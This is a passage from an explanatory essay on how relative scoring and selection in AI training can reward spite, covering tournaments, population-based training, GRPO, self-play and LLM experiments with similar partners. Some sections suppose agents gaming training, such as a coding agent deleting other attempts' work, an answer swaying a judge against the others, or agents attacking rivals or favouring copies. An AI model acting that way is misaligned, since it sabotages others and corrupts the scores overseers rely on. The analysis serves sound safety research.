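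The second column depends on a related model. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, describes a 2011 result by Hilbe for an infinite population in which individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of *N*. Apart from a constant factor that only changes the speed of evolution, Hilbe's equation is the spiteful replicator dynamic with β equal to 1/(*N* − 1). So β depends on how many agents selection compares at once, however large the total population is. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) makes a compatible point about biology, noting that earlier models that found selection for spite had often implicitly assumed local competition.

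Morgan and Steiglitz expect β to be small in nature, because an animal's survival rarely depends on a single encounter. AI developers can't assume β will be small, because they choose the rule for replacing agents. If they repeatedly match two agents in a mixed-motive game and replace the lower scorer with a copy of the higher scorer, they set β to 1, even in a population of thousands.

### Population size in the ultimatum game

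Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated populations playing the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Each player both made and received offers, and could offer either 10% or 50% of the total and demand at least 10% or 50%. Patra and colleagues call a strategy spiteful if it offers 10% but demands at least 50%.

Some players were also prejudiced. They made better offers to other prejudiced players and demanded less from them, and treated everyone else worse. In large populations under strong selection, spiteful strategies nearly disappeared when this adjustment was below 20 percentage points, but made up about half the population when it was above 20. With an adjustment of 15 points, two prejudiced players with the spiteful strategy offered each other 25% but demanded 35%, so they made no deal. At 25 points, they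 offered 35% and demanded 25%, so they could trade with each other while still treating outsiders badly.

Whether spite was more common in larger populations depended on the strength of selection, meaning how reliably higher payoffs lead to more copies. In a model of long-run evolution with moderate selection, spite above the threshold was more common among 100 players than among 20 or 10. When Patra and colleagues made selection 100 times stronger, spite was rarer in larger populations.

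The second result agrees with the prediction that large populations discourage spite, but it's weak support for the formula. Patra and colleagues attribute it to the spiteful strategy being only weakly stable, which lets mutants invade more easily in a large population, and not to diluted harm. The concessions between prejudiced players also matter a great deal. When players were hostile to outsiders but didn't favour insiders, Patra and colleagues found no sharp rise in spite. Their study is better evidence that discrimination can sustain harsh behaviour than that adding agents to a pool will prevent it.

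### When two front-runners compete

Scoring agents relative to an average is a mild form of competition. Many selection rules used in practice are harsher and keep only the winner or those above a cut-off. Under these rules, the size of the pool matters less than how many agents score closely enough to compete for the same place.

Suppose there are 100 agents and developers copy only the best. One agent has 60 points, a second has 57 and no other agent has more than 40. The second can again give up 1 point to make a rival lose 5. If developers scored each agent relative to the average of the others, attacking the leader would lower the second agent's score by 1 − 5/99, or about 0.95. But under winner-takes-all selection, the attack leaves the second agent with 56 points and the leader with 55, so the second agent wins. The leader has the same incentive to attack first, and the other 98 agents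 score too low to affect either agent's incentive.

Caspar Oesterheld raises this case in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, and adds that it requires the two front-runners to recognise each other. If the second agent attacks a random opponent, it has only a 1 in 99 chance of hitting the leader and otherwise wastes its point. If it attacks everyone, it falls far behind. In training, recognition could be crude. An agent might learn to attack any opponent that plays unusually well, even if it doesn't track identities and has no information about the ranking. Selection would favour that habit if strong opponents were usually close rivals.

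A cut-off at the bottom creates a similar incentive. If developers replace the worst two agents out of ten, the ninth-place agent can save itself by pushing the eighth-place agent below it. Competition for the last safe place could therefore be intense even if most agents have no reason to harm each other.

Winner-takes-all selection is also known to favor risky strategies over reliable ones. Oesterheld compares a strategy that reliably earns 90 points with one that has a 10% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. The reliable strategy is far better on average, but if it usually finishes between tenth and twentieth, only the risky one has a chance of first place. Developers who want dependable agents therefore have a reason to avoid winner-takes-all selection even if they aren't worried about spite.

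### Leagues, populations and grouped answers

Relative scoring creates a new incentive to harm others only if agents can affect one another's results and the game is not already zero-sum. Common training methods often fail one of these conditions.

In the AlphaStar league, the agents had opposed interests because the game's reward was win-or-lose. Without the league's rankings, they would still have had to make their opponents lose.

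Population-based training uses rank directly, because weak members copy stronger ones. Jaderberg and colleagues, who introduced the method, measure each member by its average return on the task or its performance on test data. In one version they suggest, members copy the single best performer. The networks trained on Atari played separately, so they couldn't attack each other and *h* in the formula is zero, even though copying the best performer resembles winner-takes-all selection.

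The method would reward harm if developers applied it to a mixed-motive game in which members of the population met each other. Between copying events, gradient updates train each network on its own return, which discourages it from giving up points to hurt a rival, but the copying step favours networks that gave up those points if doing so improved their rank. Gradient updates are far more frequent and would probably outweigh copying in many cases, especially if the harmful habit lost the network many points. They might not if selection also acted on the reward, as in the Capture the Flag experiment, where agents inherited a table that determined what the gradient updates rewarded.

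Language-model developers use another kind of relative scoring, called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The training system then computes

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / spread of scores in the group

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The group's average does the job of V, the predicted reward in the update described at the start. If a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, the average is 0.25. Before the division, each right answer therefore gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

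In ordinary GRPO, the model writes each answer separately, so no answer can damage another. An answer would still get a bigger advantage if the other seven were worse, which makes GRPO resemble the pool of rivals, but training can only reward the model for answering well or for fooling the scorer.

This safeguard depends on how developers set up the training. If several attempts by a coding agent shared files on one computer and were still scored against each other, an attempt that deleted the others' work would get a higher advantage. A weaker version of the problem could arise if a judge read all the answers together and one answer could persuade it that the others were wrong. Both are inferences from the formula that no experiment has tested, but they suggest that developers should keep attempts separate when scoring them against each other.

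| Kind of training | Does scoring or selection compare agents or answers? | Can one lower another's result? | What would reward harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar league | Yes, through wins and losses | Yes | The rules of the game |
| Population-based training on separate Atari games | Yes, when members copy each other | No | Nothing |
| Population-based training in a shared mixed-motive game | Yes, when members copy each other | Yes | The ranking |
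| GRPO with separate attempts | Yes, within each group | No | Nothing |
| Own points in a shared mixed-motive game | No | Yes | Only a benefit to the attacker, such as more apples |

### Ranking agents against those they never play

The most direct remedy is to score agents on their own results. Oesterheld also considers this the most principled way to run a tournament, so that a strategy that earns 100 points receives $100. He thinks it is impractical for people, because organisers would have to pay every entrant and couldn't stop the public from giving the winner extra prestige. Charging an entry fee might bring the tournament under gambling law.

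AI training avoids these problems, since rewards are only numbers and cost nothing to hand out. But developers don't have the resources to keep every variant. If ten variants compete for two places, one variant's success must reduce another's chances, however developers calculate the scores. They could instead keep every variant that passes a fixed standard, but they wouldn't know in advance how many would pass or how much computing power they would need.

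Oesterheld therefore proposes a way to keep the ranking but remove the incentive to harm others. Organisers split the participants at random into two groups. Participants play only against the other group, and organisers rank them only against their own. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 5 from an opponent falls behind the rest of its own group and gains nothing in return, because the opponent is ranked separately. Conferences can use a similar rule when choosing papers, by ensuring that nobody reviews a paper that competes with their own.

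Splitting the entrants gives organisers less information about each one. In an ordinary tournament with 40 entrants, each plays 39 opponents. With an even split, each plays only 20, although Oesterheld gives 19. If results against different opponents vary independently, the uncertainty in each entrant's average rises by about 40%, so organisers are more likely to pick the wrong winner. This matters less in a very large tournament, but the incentive to harm a random opponent is also weaker there.

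Outsiders can undo the remedy by comparing entrants across the two groups. If organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce an overall winner. Published scores also let people compare the groups, and entrants who care about that comparison will again want to hurt their opponents. Oesterheld considers publishing only how far each score falls below the group's best. But if both groups contain the same simple strategy, such as one that always defects, a reader could use its two results to work out how the groups' scores compare. Publishing only the rankings would prevent this, though it would hide whether second place was close to first.

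AI developers face a simpler version of this problem, because only the rule for copying and discarding agents affects which ones survive, whether or not they care about prestige. Developers could split agents into two groups and let each agent copy only from its own group and play only against the other. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) already uses a model with this structure to evaluate game-playing agents, though for reasons unrelated to spite. Each role in a game has its own population, and individuals play against other populations but copy strategies within their own. This separation would protect less against spite if developers finished by choosing the single best agent from both groups, and the protection would largely disappear if they did so repeatedly and bred new agents from each winner.

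Another gap remains if opponents remember earlier matches. An agent in A could provoke an opponent in B into attacking the next member of A it met, and so harm a rival without ever playing it. Developers could close this gap by erasing the agents' memory between matches.

Neither the split nor absolute scoring changes a zero-sum game. In chess, an agent in group A can still win only if its opponent in group B loses, however developers rank the agents. Developers who want training to penalise pointless harm have to change the game so that agents can sometimes give up some of their own payoff to harm others, and then score each agent on the payoff it has left.

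## Does a reputation for spite pay?

Spite can raise an agent's score even if developers score each agent on its own points, regardless of rank. This only happens if other agents know about the spite and give way because of it. Economists have studied this since the 1990s and have found that whether spite helps depends on the game and on how much the players know about each other.

### Selection on preferences

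Their main tool is the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In simpler evolutionary models, agents inherit actions. In the indirect approach, they inherit preferences and choose whatever action best satisfies them, but selection depends only on the resulting material payoffs, such as food, money or points. Caring about something other than its own payoff can therefore raise an agent's payoff.

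*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1998) used this approach to ask whether altruists could survive in competition with selfish agents. According to the 1994 working paper of the same title, the answer depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if one player doing more leads the other to do more, and substitutes if it leads the other to do less. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bolle, 2000) and *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (Possajennikov, 2000) then extended the model to spite.

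### A worked example

Suppose two agents take *x* and *y* units from a shared supply, and each unit is worth 12 − *x* − *y*. The first agent's payoff is then

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*)

and the second agent's is *y*(12 − *x* − *y*). Each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's. A selfish agent has an α of 0 and a spiteful one has a negative α (the earlier examples wrote the same weight as −*k*).

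A selfish agent does best by taking 6 minus half of what its rival takes. A spiteful agent with an α of −1/3 does best by taking 6 minus a third of what its rival takes, because it also benefits from making the rival's units less valuable. The spiteful agent therefore cuts back less when its rival takes more, so a selfish rival that knows this takes less.

| Situation | Agent takes | Rival takes | Agent earns | Rival earns |
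|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are selfish | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent is spiteful and its selfish rival knows | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| Both are spiteful and both know | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Agent is spiteful and its selfish rival doesn't know | 4.67 | 4 | 15.56 | 13.33 |
| Agent is selfish but its selfish rival thinks it is spiteful | 4.2 | 3.6 | 17.64 | 15.12 |

A spiteful newcomer in a selfish population earns 17.28 when everyone else earns 16, so spite spreads. Once everyone is spiteful, each agent earns only 13.5, so selection on each agent's own payoff has made the whole population poorer. Selfishness can't return, because a selfish newcomer would earn only 12.96.

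The population doesn't keep getting more spiteful, though. An agent with an α of −1 takes 6 units whatever its rival does. It earns 18 against a selfish rival, 12 against one with an α of −1/3, and nothing against another agent with an α of −1. In a population where α is −1/3, both more and less spiteful newcomers earn less than the residents.

### When the other side holds back

Possajennikov's result covers all games in which the payoff has the form

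*x*(*k* + *my* − *x*)

where *k* is now just a positive constant and *m* determines how one agent's action affects the other. The example has *k* = 12 and *m* = −1. The stable weight is

α = *m* / (2 − *m*)

for any *m* from −2 up to 1, except 0. To find it, one first works out how a rival with a given α responds to each *x*, then which *x* is best given that response, and finally which α would make an agent choose that *x*. In the example, a rival with an α of −1/3 responds by taking 6 − *x*/3. The agent's payoff is then *x*(6 − 2*x*/3), which is highest at 4.5, and that is what an agent with an α of −1/3 takes.

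A positive *m* favours altruism. If *m* is one half and *k* is still 12, two selfish agents choose 8 and earn 64 each, while two agents with the stable α of 1/3 choose 9 and earn 67.5. A lone altruist among selfish agents earns 64.26, slightly more than two selfish agents earn together in a pair, 64 each, because its partner responds to its higher effort by working harder too. The partner earns 66.94, so a developer who replaced the lower scorer of each pair would eliminate the altruist.

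In these games, *m* determines both whether an action hurts the other side and how the other side responds. A public goods game can separate the two, because effort there always helps everyone. In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña (2026) find that selection can still favour a negative weight on others' payoffs if efforts are substitutes. An agent that dislikes helping others works less, and the others work more to make up for it.

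In their model, a number σ measures how much the members' efforts depend on one another. It is 0 when efforts simply add up, and larger when each person's effort is worth more if the others also work. If the benefit grows with the square root of output and the cost with the square of effort, their formula for the weight on each other member's payoff becomes

(σ − ½) / (1.5*n* + σ − ½)

in groups of *n*. With σ at one quarter, the weight is about −0.09 in pairs and −0.02 in groups of ten. Spite of this kind is therefore weaker in larger groups, as it was under scoring relative to an average. Cheikbossian and Peña also find that when efforts are highly substitutable, a population can split into types with different social preferences. Developers who tested only a few agents from such a population might miss the malevolent type.

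Macé and colleagues suggest removing environments with strategic substitution, such as games like Chicken, from AI training. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. The Hawk–Dove game in the previous section has the same structure, since a player who is sure to face a hawk does better to yield. But sharing a scarce resource often has this structure too, so removing every such game would leave agents with little practice at a common kind of conflict.

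### When nobody can see the spite

In the example, a spiteful agent whose selfish rival doesn't know about its spite earns 15.56, less than the 16 it would have earned by being selfish, because its aggression wins no concession from the rival. The rival loses more, so a contest scored by rank could still favour the spiteful agent, though not because of its reputation.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models randomly matched players who observe each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If players never observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only its own action. In the example, the only such outcome is for both agents to take 4. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* likewise finds that only selfishness is stable when players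 don't know each other's preferences, but that spite is stable for a large set of parameters when they do.

Mild spite may raise an agent's payoff even if rivals recognise it only some of the time. Suppose the selfish rival sometimes recognises a spiteful agent and otherwise takes 4, and the spiteful agent can tell whether it has been recognised. An agent with an α of −1/3 then beats the selfish payoff of 16 if rivals recognise it more than about 26% of the time. An agent with an α of −0.1 needs to be recognised only about 8% of the time, because a small deviation from the selfish choice barely lowers its payoff when the rival doesn't recognise it.

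The quality of the information matters as well as how often agents get it. Pardo writes in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) that Dekel and colleagues' results imply that, in some games, even a very rare signal can upset an otherwise stable outcome if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo shows that an almost uninformative signal can't upset a strict equilibrium (one in which a player who changes action alone gets a lower payoff), however often players receive it. An occasional clear look at another agent's goals could therefore affect selection more than constant vague hints.

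An agent can earn more by pretending to be spiteful than by being spiteful. In the last row of the table, the rival believes that it faces a spiteful agent and takes only 3.6. The agent is actually selfish, so it takes 4.2 and earns 17.64, compared with 17.28 for a truly spiteful agent. If agents can fake spite easily, selection should favour faking it. Real spite has the advantage only if it is easier to produce or more convincing.

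### When everybody can see it

The argument that spite pays as a commitment also has a problem when agents fully know each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must then be efficient. Two spiteful agents who earn 13.5 each are far from efficient, since they would earn 18 each if both took 3.

The reason is an argument that biologists and economists call the secret handshake. A newcomer could take 4.5 against the spiteful residents but 3 against its own kind. It would then earn 13.5 against a resident, the same as residents earn against each other, and 18 against another newcomer. Residents never earn more than 13.5, so the newcomers would take over. Possajennikov's model excludes such newcomers because it allows only agents that maximise their own payoff plus a multiple of the other's.

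If agents can also choose their partners, a reputation for spite may drive partners away. A selfish agent in the example earns 16 with another selfish agent and 12.96 with a spiteful one, so it should avoid the spiteful agent. Spiteful agents would then have only each other as partners and earn 13.5. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models this kind of choice, although its main comparison isn't between spite and selfishness. Wang and Wu find that, even if agents can't see each other's types, the preferences best able to survive are those of agents that cooperate efficiently with their own type and have no interest in dealing with anyone else. Such agents are indifferent to outsiders and don't wish them harm.

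Agents in training usually can't choose whom they deal with. In the AlphaStar league, a matchmaker assigned opponents, and an agent couldn't refuse an unpleasant one. After release, customers and other AIs may have more choice, so a trait that won concessions in training could lose business later.

### Rivals that ignore the reputation

An agent can also protect itself by deciding in advance what it will do, whatever its rival's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues added such agents to the model. In the example, an agent that always takes 4 concedes nothing to a spiteful rival. One that always takes 4.5 earns 13.5 in a population of spiteful agents, the same as they do. Selection therefore does not favor the spiteful agents over it, and spite is no longer the only stable result.

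DiGiovanni and colleagues then penalized agents for complexity. Working out the best response to each opponent takes more computation than always taking the same number of units. If there is any penalty for that extra computation, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the selfish equilibrium amount every time, which is 4 in the example. A player that reasons about others' preferences can at best match this result before the penalty is subtracted.

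The comparison changes when agents play many games, because a fixed strategy needs a separate number for each game, while an agent with a general attitude to others' payoffs can apply one α to all of them. If the complexity penalty for each extra number is large enough, the general attitude does better. The penalty also weakens the secret handshake, since a newcomer has to recognise its own kind and behave differently towards everyone else, which takes a more complex strategy.

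To test this, DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents over 30 rounds. The agents divided their time between two games that differed only in *m*, and in each round almost every agent switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. In one set of runs, *m* was close to zero in one game and varied in the other. The population became spiteful when the second game's *m* was strongly negative and altruistic when it was strongly positive. When it was between about −0.1 and 0.1, the agents ended up selfish or always took a single fixed action.

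A small share of highly competitive games could determine the result. When *m* was −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, even a small proportion of the first made the population spiteful, and raising that proportion above about 10% barely changed the level of spite. A small share of strongly cooperative games could likewise make the population altruistic. Equal proportions of games with an *m* of −0.5 and 0.5 produced some altruism. So adding cooperative games to an AI's training might reduce spite, but weakly cooperative games might not offset even a few strongly competitive ones.

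These results depend on the size of the penalties. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each extra number to roughly the smallest value that reliably made one general attitude win. This was 100 to 200 times the penalty for reasoning about the opponent. They acknowledge that the ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops a general way of reasoning only once, while it has to learn each special rule and recognise when to use it.

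They suggest that the model might also apply to reinforcement learning, because developers often penalise complex policies and neural networks seem to learn simple functions more readily. This is plausible but speculative. Training doesn't add a separate penalty for each rule a network learns, and nobody has shown that a preference about others' payoffs is simpler for a network than a set of habits that produces the same behaviour.

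### Can agents in training read one another?

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents know each other's preferences. They justify this with older results showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs correctly learn to predict each other well. They also acknowledge that players often have reasons to send misleading signals.

Most agents in the experiments described so far couldn't inspect each other's goals and could at most learn from behaviour. Ordinary gradient updates also don't necessarily reward an agent for changing how its rivals learn. Suppose a spiteful agent takes 4.8 in the example and its rival has learned to take 3.6. If the game ends after one choice, the update depends only on payoffs against the rival's current behaviour, so it doesn't reward the agent for keeping the rival at 3.6. Taking 4.2 would earn 17.64 instead of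 17.28, so training moves the agent towards 4.2. The rival then learns to take 3.9, the agent moves to 4.05, and both end up near 4, with the agent's reputation for spite gone.

The same kind of update could reinforce spite if the rival responded within the game. An agent that punished every intrusion early in a long match might teach its rival to keep away, and the points it gained later would count towards its reward. Language-model agents are better able to respond this way than a small game-playing network, because they can read a transcript and change their behaviour without a parameter update. In the donation game described earlier, they also saw records of what other agents had given. A record of giving up points to retaliate could intimidate rivals in the same way that a record of generosity attracts donations.

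Slower selection on agents' rewards could also favour spite. In the Capture the Flag experiment, selection acted on each agent's table of internal rewards. This is close to the indirect evolutionary approach, with the table serving as the inherited preference. If researchers used the method in a mixed-motive game with strategic substitutes, a table that rewarded an opponent's losses might spread because opponents learned to back down. But each agent met many others, so its opponents would have to recognise it, or at least adapt to it during the match. Otherwise they would learn to play against the average member of the population, and one agent's spite would hardly affect how they played.

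Developers could weaken the incentive to build a reputation for spite by hiding agents' identities and erasing their memories between matches. That would also make it harder for agents to benefit from a reputation for generosity, so it could remove a source of cooperation. And it wouldn't stop an agent from intimidating its opponent within a single long match.

### Is a less spiteful AI easier to exploit?

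If a reputation for spite wins concessions, an AI that loses the reputation may lose the concessions too. In the earlier bargaining example, two AIs divide 10 units or fight. Suppose one AI knows the other's preferences and can make it a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A selfish AI would accept anything above 3, but an AI that puts a weight of minus one half on its rival's units would reject anything below 4.33. If developers removed the spite, their AI would get up to 1.33 units less, which they would regret if their AI was aligned and its rival was not.

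Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small for two reasons. Rivals may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences. They may also have committed themselves to a demand before learning anything about the AI, in which case they will make the same demand whether it is spiteful or selfish.

In the shared-supply example, an agent benefits from losing its spite if its rival doesn't respond. Suppose both agents have an α of −1/3 and developers make one of them selfish. If the rival keeps taking 4.5, the changed agent takes 3.75 and its payoff rises from 13.5 to 14.06, because its spite had been lowering its own payoff without influencing the rival. If the rival notices the change and responds, the changed agent's payoff drops to 12.96 and the rival's rises to 17.28.

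The reply is weaker for AIs that can inspect each other's code, or whose developers publish how they train them. A developer who announced that it had removed all vengefulness from its AI would be telling rivals that they need not fear the AI's revenge. Macé and colleagues add that their proposals matter most if alignment fails. In that case, the AI that gets worse deals would probably be misaligned, so people would have less reason to want it to bargain well.

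An AI also doesn't need spite to be hard to exploit if it can credibly commit to an action. The agent that always takes 4.5 earns as much against spiteful rivals as a spiteful agent does, as long as those rivals know it won't change its action. Macé and colleagues want to find punishment policies that let AIs deter others without making them vengeful. A fixed, publicly known response to particular offences would be one candidate. But it can be wrong for a situation its designers didn't foresee, whereas an agent that reasons about each case can adjust.

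## What changes when the rivals are close copies?

Agents in training often compete with near-copies of themselves. In self-play, the opponent has the same parameters or slightly older ones, and in a population, copies of the best agents soon fill the pool. Even identical parameters aren't enough to make agents help each other, though animals often help their close relatives. How copies learn to treat each other depends on which agents meet and whose points count towards the score.

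### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two copies of one network play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. The copies share their parameters, so they cooperate with the same probability, *p*. Both earn more if they always cooperate than if they always defect, so it seems that training should teach them to cooperate.

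Ordinary self-play teaches them to defect. The update treats the opponent as a fixed part of the situation and favours whichever action earns more against it. Defecting earns 2 more points than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, a small increase in the agent's own chance of cooperating therefore changes its expected score at the rate

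−(1 + *q*)

which is negative for every *q*. Training lowers *p*, and since the opponent has the same parameters, it becomes less cooperative too. This continues until both copies defect and earn 1.

Scoring the network against itself reverses the result. Its expected score is then 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The slope is

3 − 2*p* = −(1 + *p*) + (4 − *p*)

The term −(1 + *p*) is what a copy loses by cooperating more, and (4 − *p*) is what the other copy gains. Ordinary self-play includes only the first term. Developers could include the second by crediting every action with both copies' points, much as OpenAI did for the five heroes on a Dota 2 team.

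In zero-sum games such as chess, it makes sense to reward each copy only for its own result, because a network credited with both results would always score zero and learn nothing. Developers who use the same method in a mixed-motive game will teach the copies to defect, though this defection is selfish rather than spiteful.

### Testing a variant against itself or against the pool

Which variants developers keep also depends on who plays whom. Suppose every agent in a pool always defects, and one new variant always cooperates. If developers test the variant against a copy of itself, it scores 3, while the originals score 1 against their own copies. If they test it against the unchanged pool, it scores 0 and they discard it.

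Real matchmaking could fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the chance that an agent faces its own copy, and suppose it otherwise faces a random member of the pool. The table shows what a rare variant earns.

| *r* | Lone cooperator among defectors, who earn 1 | Lone defector among cooperators, who earn 3 | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Defection |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | A mixture, with about one third cooperators |
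| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Cooperation |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Cooperation |

Cooperators can enter a pool of defectors once *r* exceeds one third, and they can keep defectors out once it exceeds one half.

The *r* in the table is the relatedness in Hamilton's rule, here positive instead of negative, so selection favours helping when *r* times the benefit exceeds the cost. In the donation game, where the giver loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, selection favours giving when *r* is above one half. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two thresholds instead of one because its costs and benefits depend on what the opponent does.

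Relatedness depends on whether the recipients of help are especially likely to share the trait that causes the helping, not on how similar they are overall. Suppose 100 networks share 99.9% of their parameters, and one has a small change that makes it help its opponents. If it plays the other 99, all of its help goes to networks without the change. This raises their rewards and lowers its own, so selection removes the change even though the networks are nearly identical.

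### Kin that compete with one another

Even when help reaches relatives, helping can fail to spread if those relatives then compete for the same places. The biologist Peter Taylor showed this in 1992 with a model of animals that help their neighbours and whose offspring mostly settle nearby. Settling nearby makes neighbours more closely related, which favours helping. But the extra offspring produced by the help crowd out other neighbours' offspring, who are also kin. In Taylor's model, the two effects cancel exactly.

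A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an act costs the helper *c* and gives *b* to a relative. Together they gain *b* − *c*, and if competition is entirely local, this displaces the same amount of success among other relatives. If all of them have relatedness *r* to the helper, the total effect is

*rb* − *c* − *r*(*b* − *c*) = −*c*(1 − *r*)

The size of the benefit no longer matters. Selection opposes the act whenever it harms the helper at all and *r* is below 1.

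In later models, helping can spread if competition takes place over a wider area than the helping, for instance when groups of relatives move away together. Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in 2004 with bacteria, some of which release a molecule that collects iron for their neighbours as well as for themselves. The bacteria that released it did better when their neighbours were close relatives and when competition was less local. The grid simulation by Grund and colleagues is also consistent with this, since friendly neighbourhoods had more offspring than others.

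Whether cooperation spreads can depend on whether AI developers rank agents within groups or across them. Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one made up of defectors and the other of nine cooperators and one defector. Every agent plays each member of its own group once. The cooperators average 2.67 points a game, the defector among them gets 5, and everyone in the other group gets 1. If developers rank all twenty together and keep the best ten, nine of the survivors are cooperators, which doubles the cooperators' share from 45% to 90%. If they keep the best five from each group, only four survivors are cooperators, and the share falls to 40%. The defector in the mixed group survives either way, and its copies will go on exploiting cooperators unless developers start each new group from copies of a single agent.

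In Oesterheld's split tournament, agents play one group and compete with another for places, so an agent can't gain places for its own copies by helping an opponent. Developers who use this design to discourage spite should not expect it to produce kindness as well.

Copies can also make harming others more advantageous. Suppose developers will keep the top two of four agents, which have 60, 53, 50 and 40 points, and the agents with 50 and 40 points are copies of each other. The agent with 40 points has no chance of surviving. But if it gives up 1 point to lower the 53-point agent's score by 5, its copy moves into second place and survives. A habit of attacking non-copies could spread this way if agents can tell which rivals are their copies.

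### Rewarding agents for the survival of their kin

Developers can also build kinship into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents strings of numbers that served as genes. At each step, an agent's reward was the sum of the fractions of genes it shared with each living agent, including itself. An agent with two living siblings that each shared half its genes would get 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2. When an agent died, it received a final reward for its relatives' expected survival afterwards. This reward weights relatives in the same proportions as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight first cousins.

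One simulated world began with five agents that had different genes, and their offspring were exact genetic copies. Agents had to collect food, and one that killed a neighbour took half the food its victim had collected. They first learned to attack everyone. As births increased, relatives met more often and violence within families peaked. Agents then learned to spare their relatives, and finally those too old to breed let younger relatives kill and eat them.

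Each agent's input included a number for its kinship with every agent it could see. Abrantes and colleagues describe the agents as learning to recognise their kin, but the agents only had to learn how to use these numbers. The genes also didn't encode behaviour, so the experiment shows what agents can learn from a reward for kin, but not whether selection alone would produce concern for kin.

A second simulated world tests more directly whether copies are naturally kind to each other. A single network controlled every agent there, and offspring had two parents and 32 genes. At the start of each simulation, the agents shared no genes, and approaching another agent often led to an attack. Copies of the same network attacked each other because the reward gave them no credit for each other's survival. A successful attack also won food, so selfishness is enough to explain the attacks without spite.

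### Agents that can see how similar they are

Similarity might lead to cooperation if agents can observe it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player several points and defecting gives the defector 1 point. Before choosing, each player sees a noisy measure of how much their policies differ, and cooperates if the measure is no higher than its own threshold.

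Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 points, defecting gains a player 1 point, and the measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. That player now defects whenever its error exceeds 0.8, which happens 20% of the time and gains it 0.2 points on average. The other player defects whenever its error exceeds 0.9, which happens 10% of the time, so the first player loses 0.3 points on average. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves the first player 0.1 points worse off.

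Always defecting is stable too, so agents still have to find the cooperative solution. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find it in a more complicated version of the game, where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. Two separate networks took turns adapting to each other's current policy. In 26 runs without special preparation, they generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26. This matches the calculation for self-play, since each network treated the other as fixed.

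In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random opponents, using the scoring rule that favours cooperation in the first example. The networks then reached partial cooperation in 26 runs, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77. The effect of this initial training only partly lasted, because the networks quickly became less cooperative once they began adapting to each other.

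Some language models cooperate with partners they are told are similar, without being trained to do so. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its partner was. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

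The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the players' total welfare. Many treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner would do, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Suppose the partner has a chance *b* of making the same choice and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used in this section, cooperating earns 3*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more if *b* is above one third. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting earns 5 − 4*b* on average, and cooperating earns more only if *b* is above about 71%. Models made both assumptions, but the first was more common. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that it couldn't influence its partner's choice, so it defected even when *b* was 100%.

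This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. If each of nine partners has an independent 90% chance of following an agent's example, all nine will follow it only 39% of the time. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder when the game had more than two players.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with supposedly similar partners even when the researchers said the similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. A rival could easily exploit such models by faking similarity. The models were also unlikely to have been acting on an accurate judgement of how their partner would behave.

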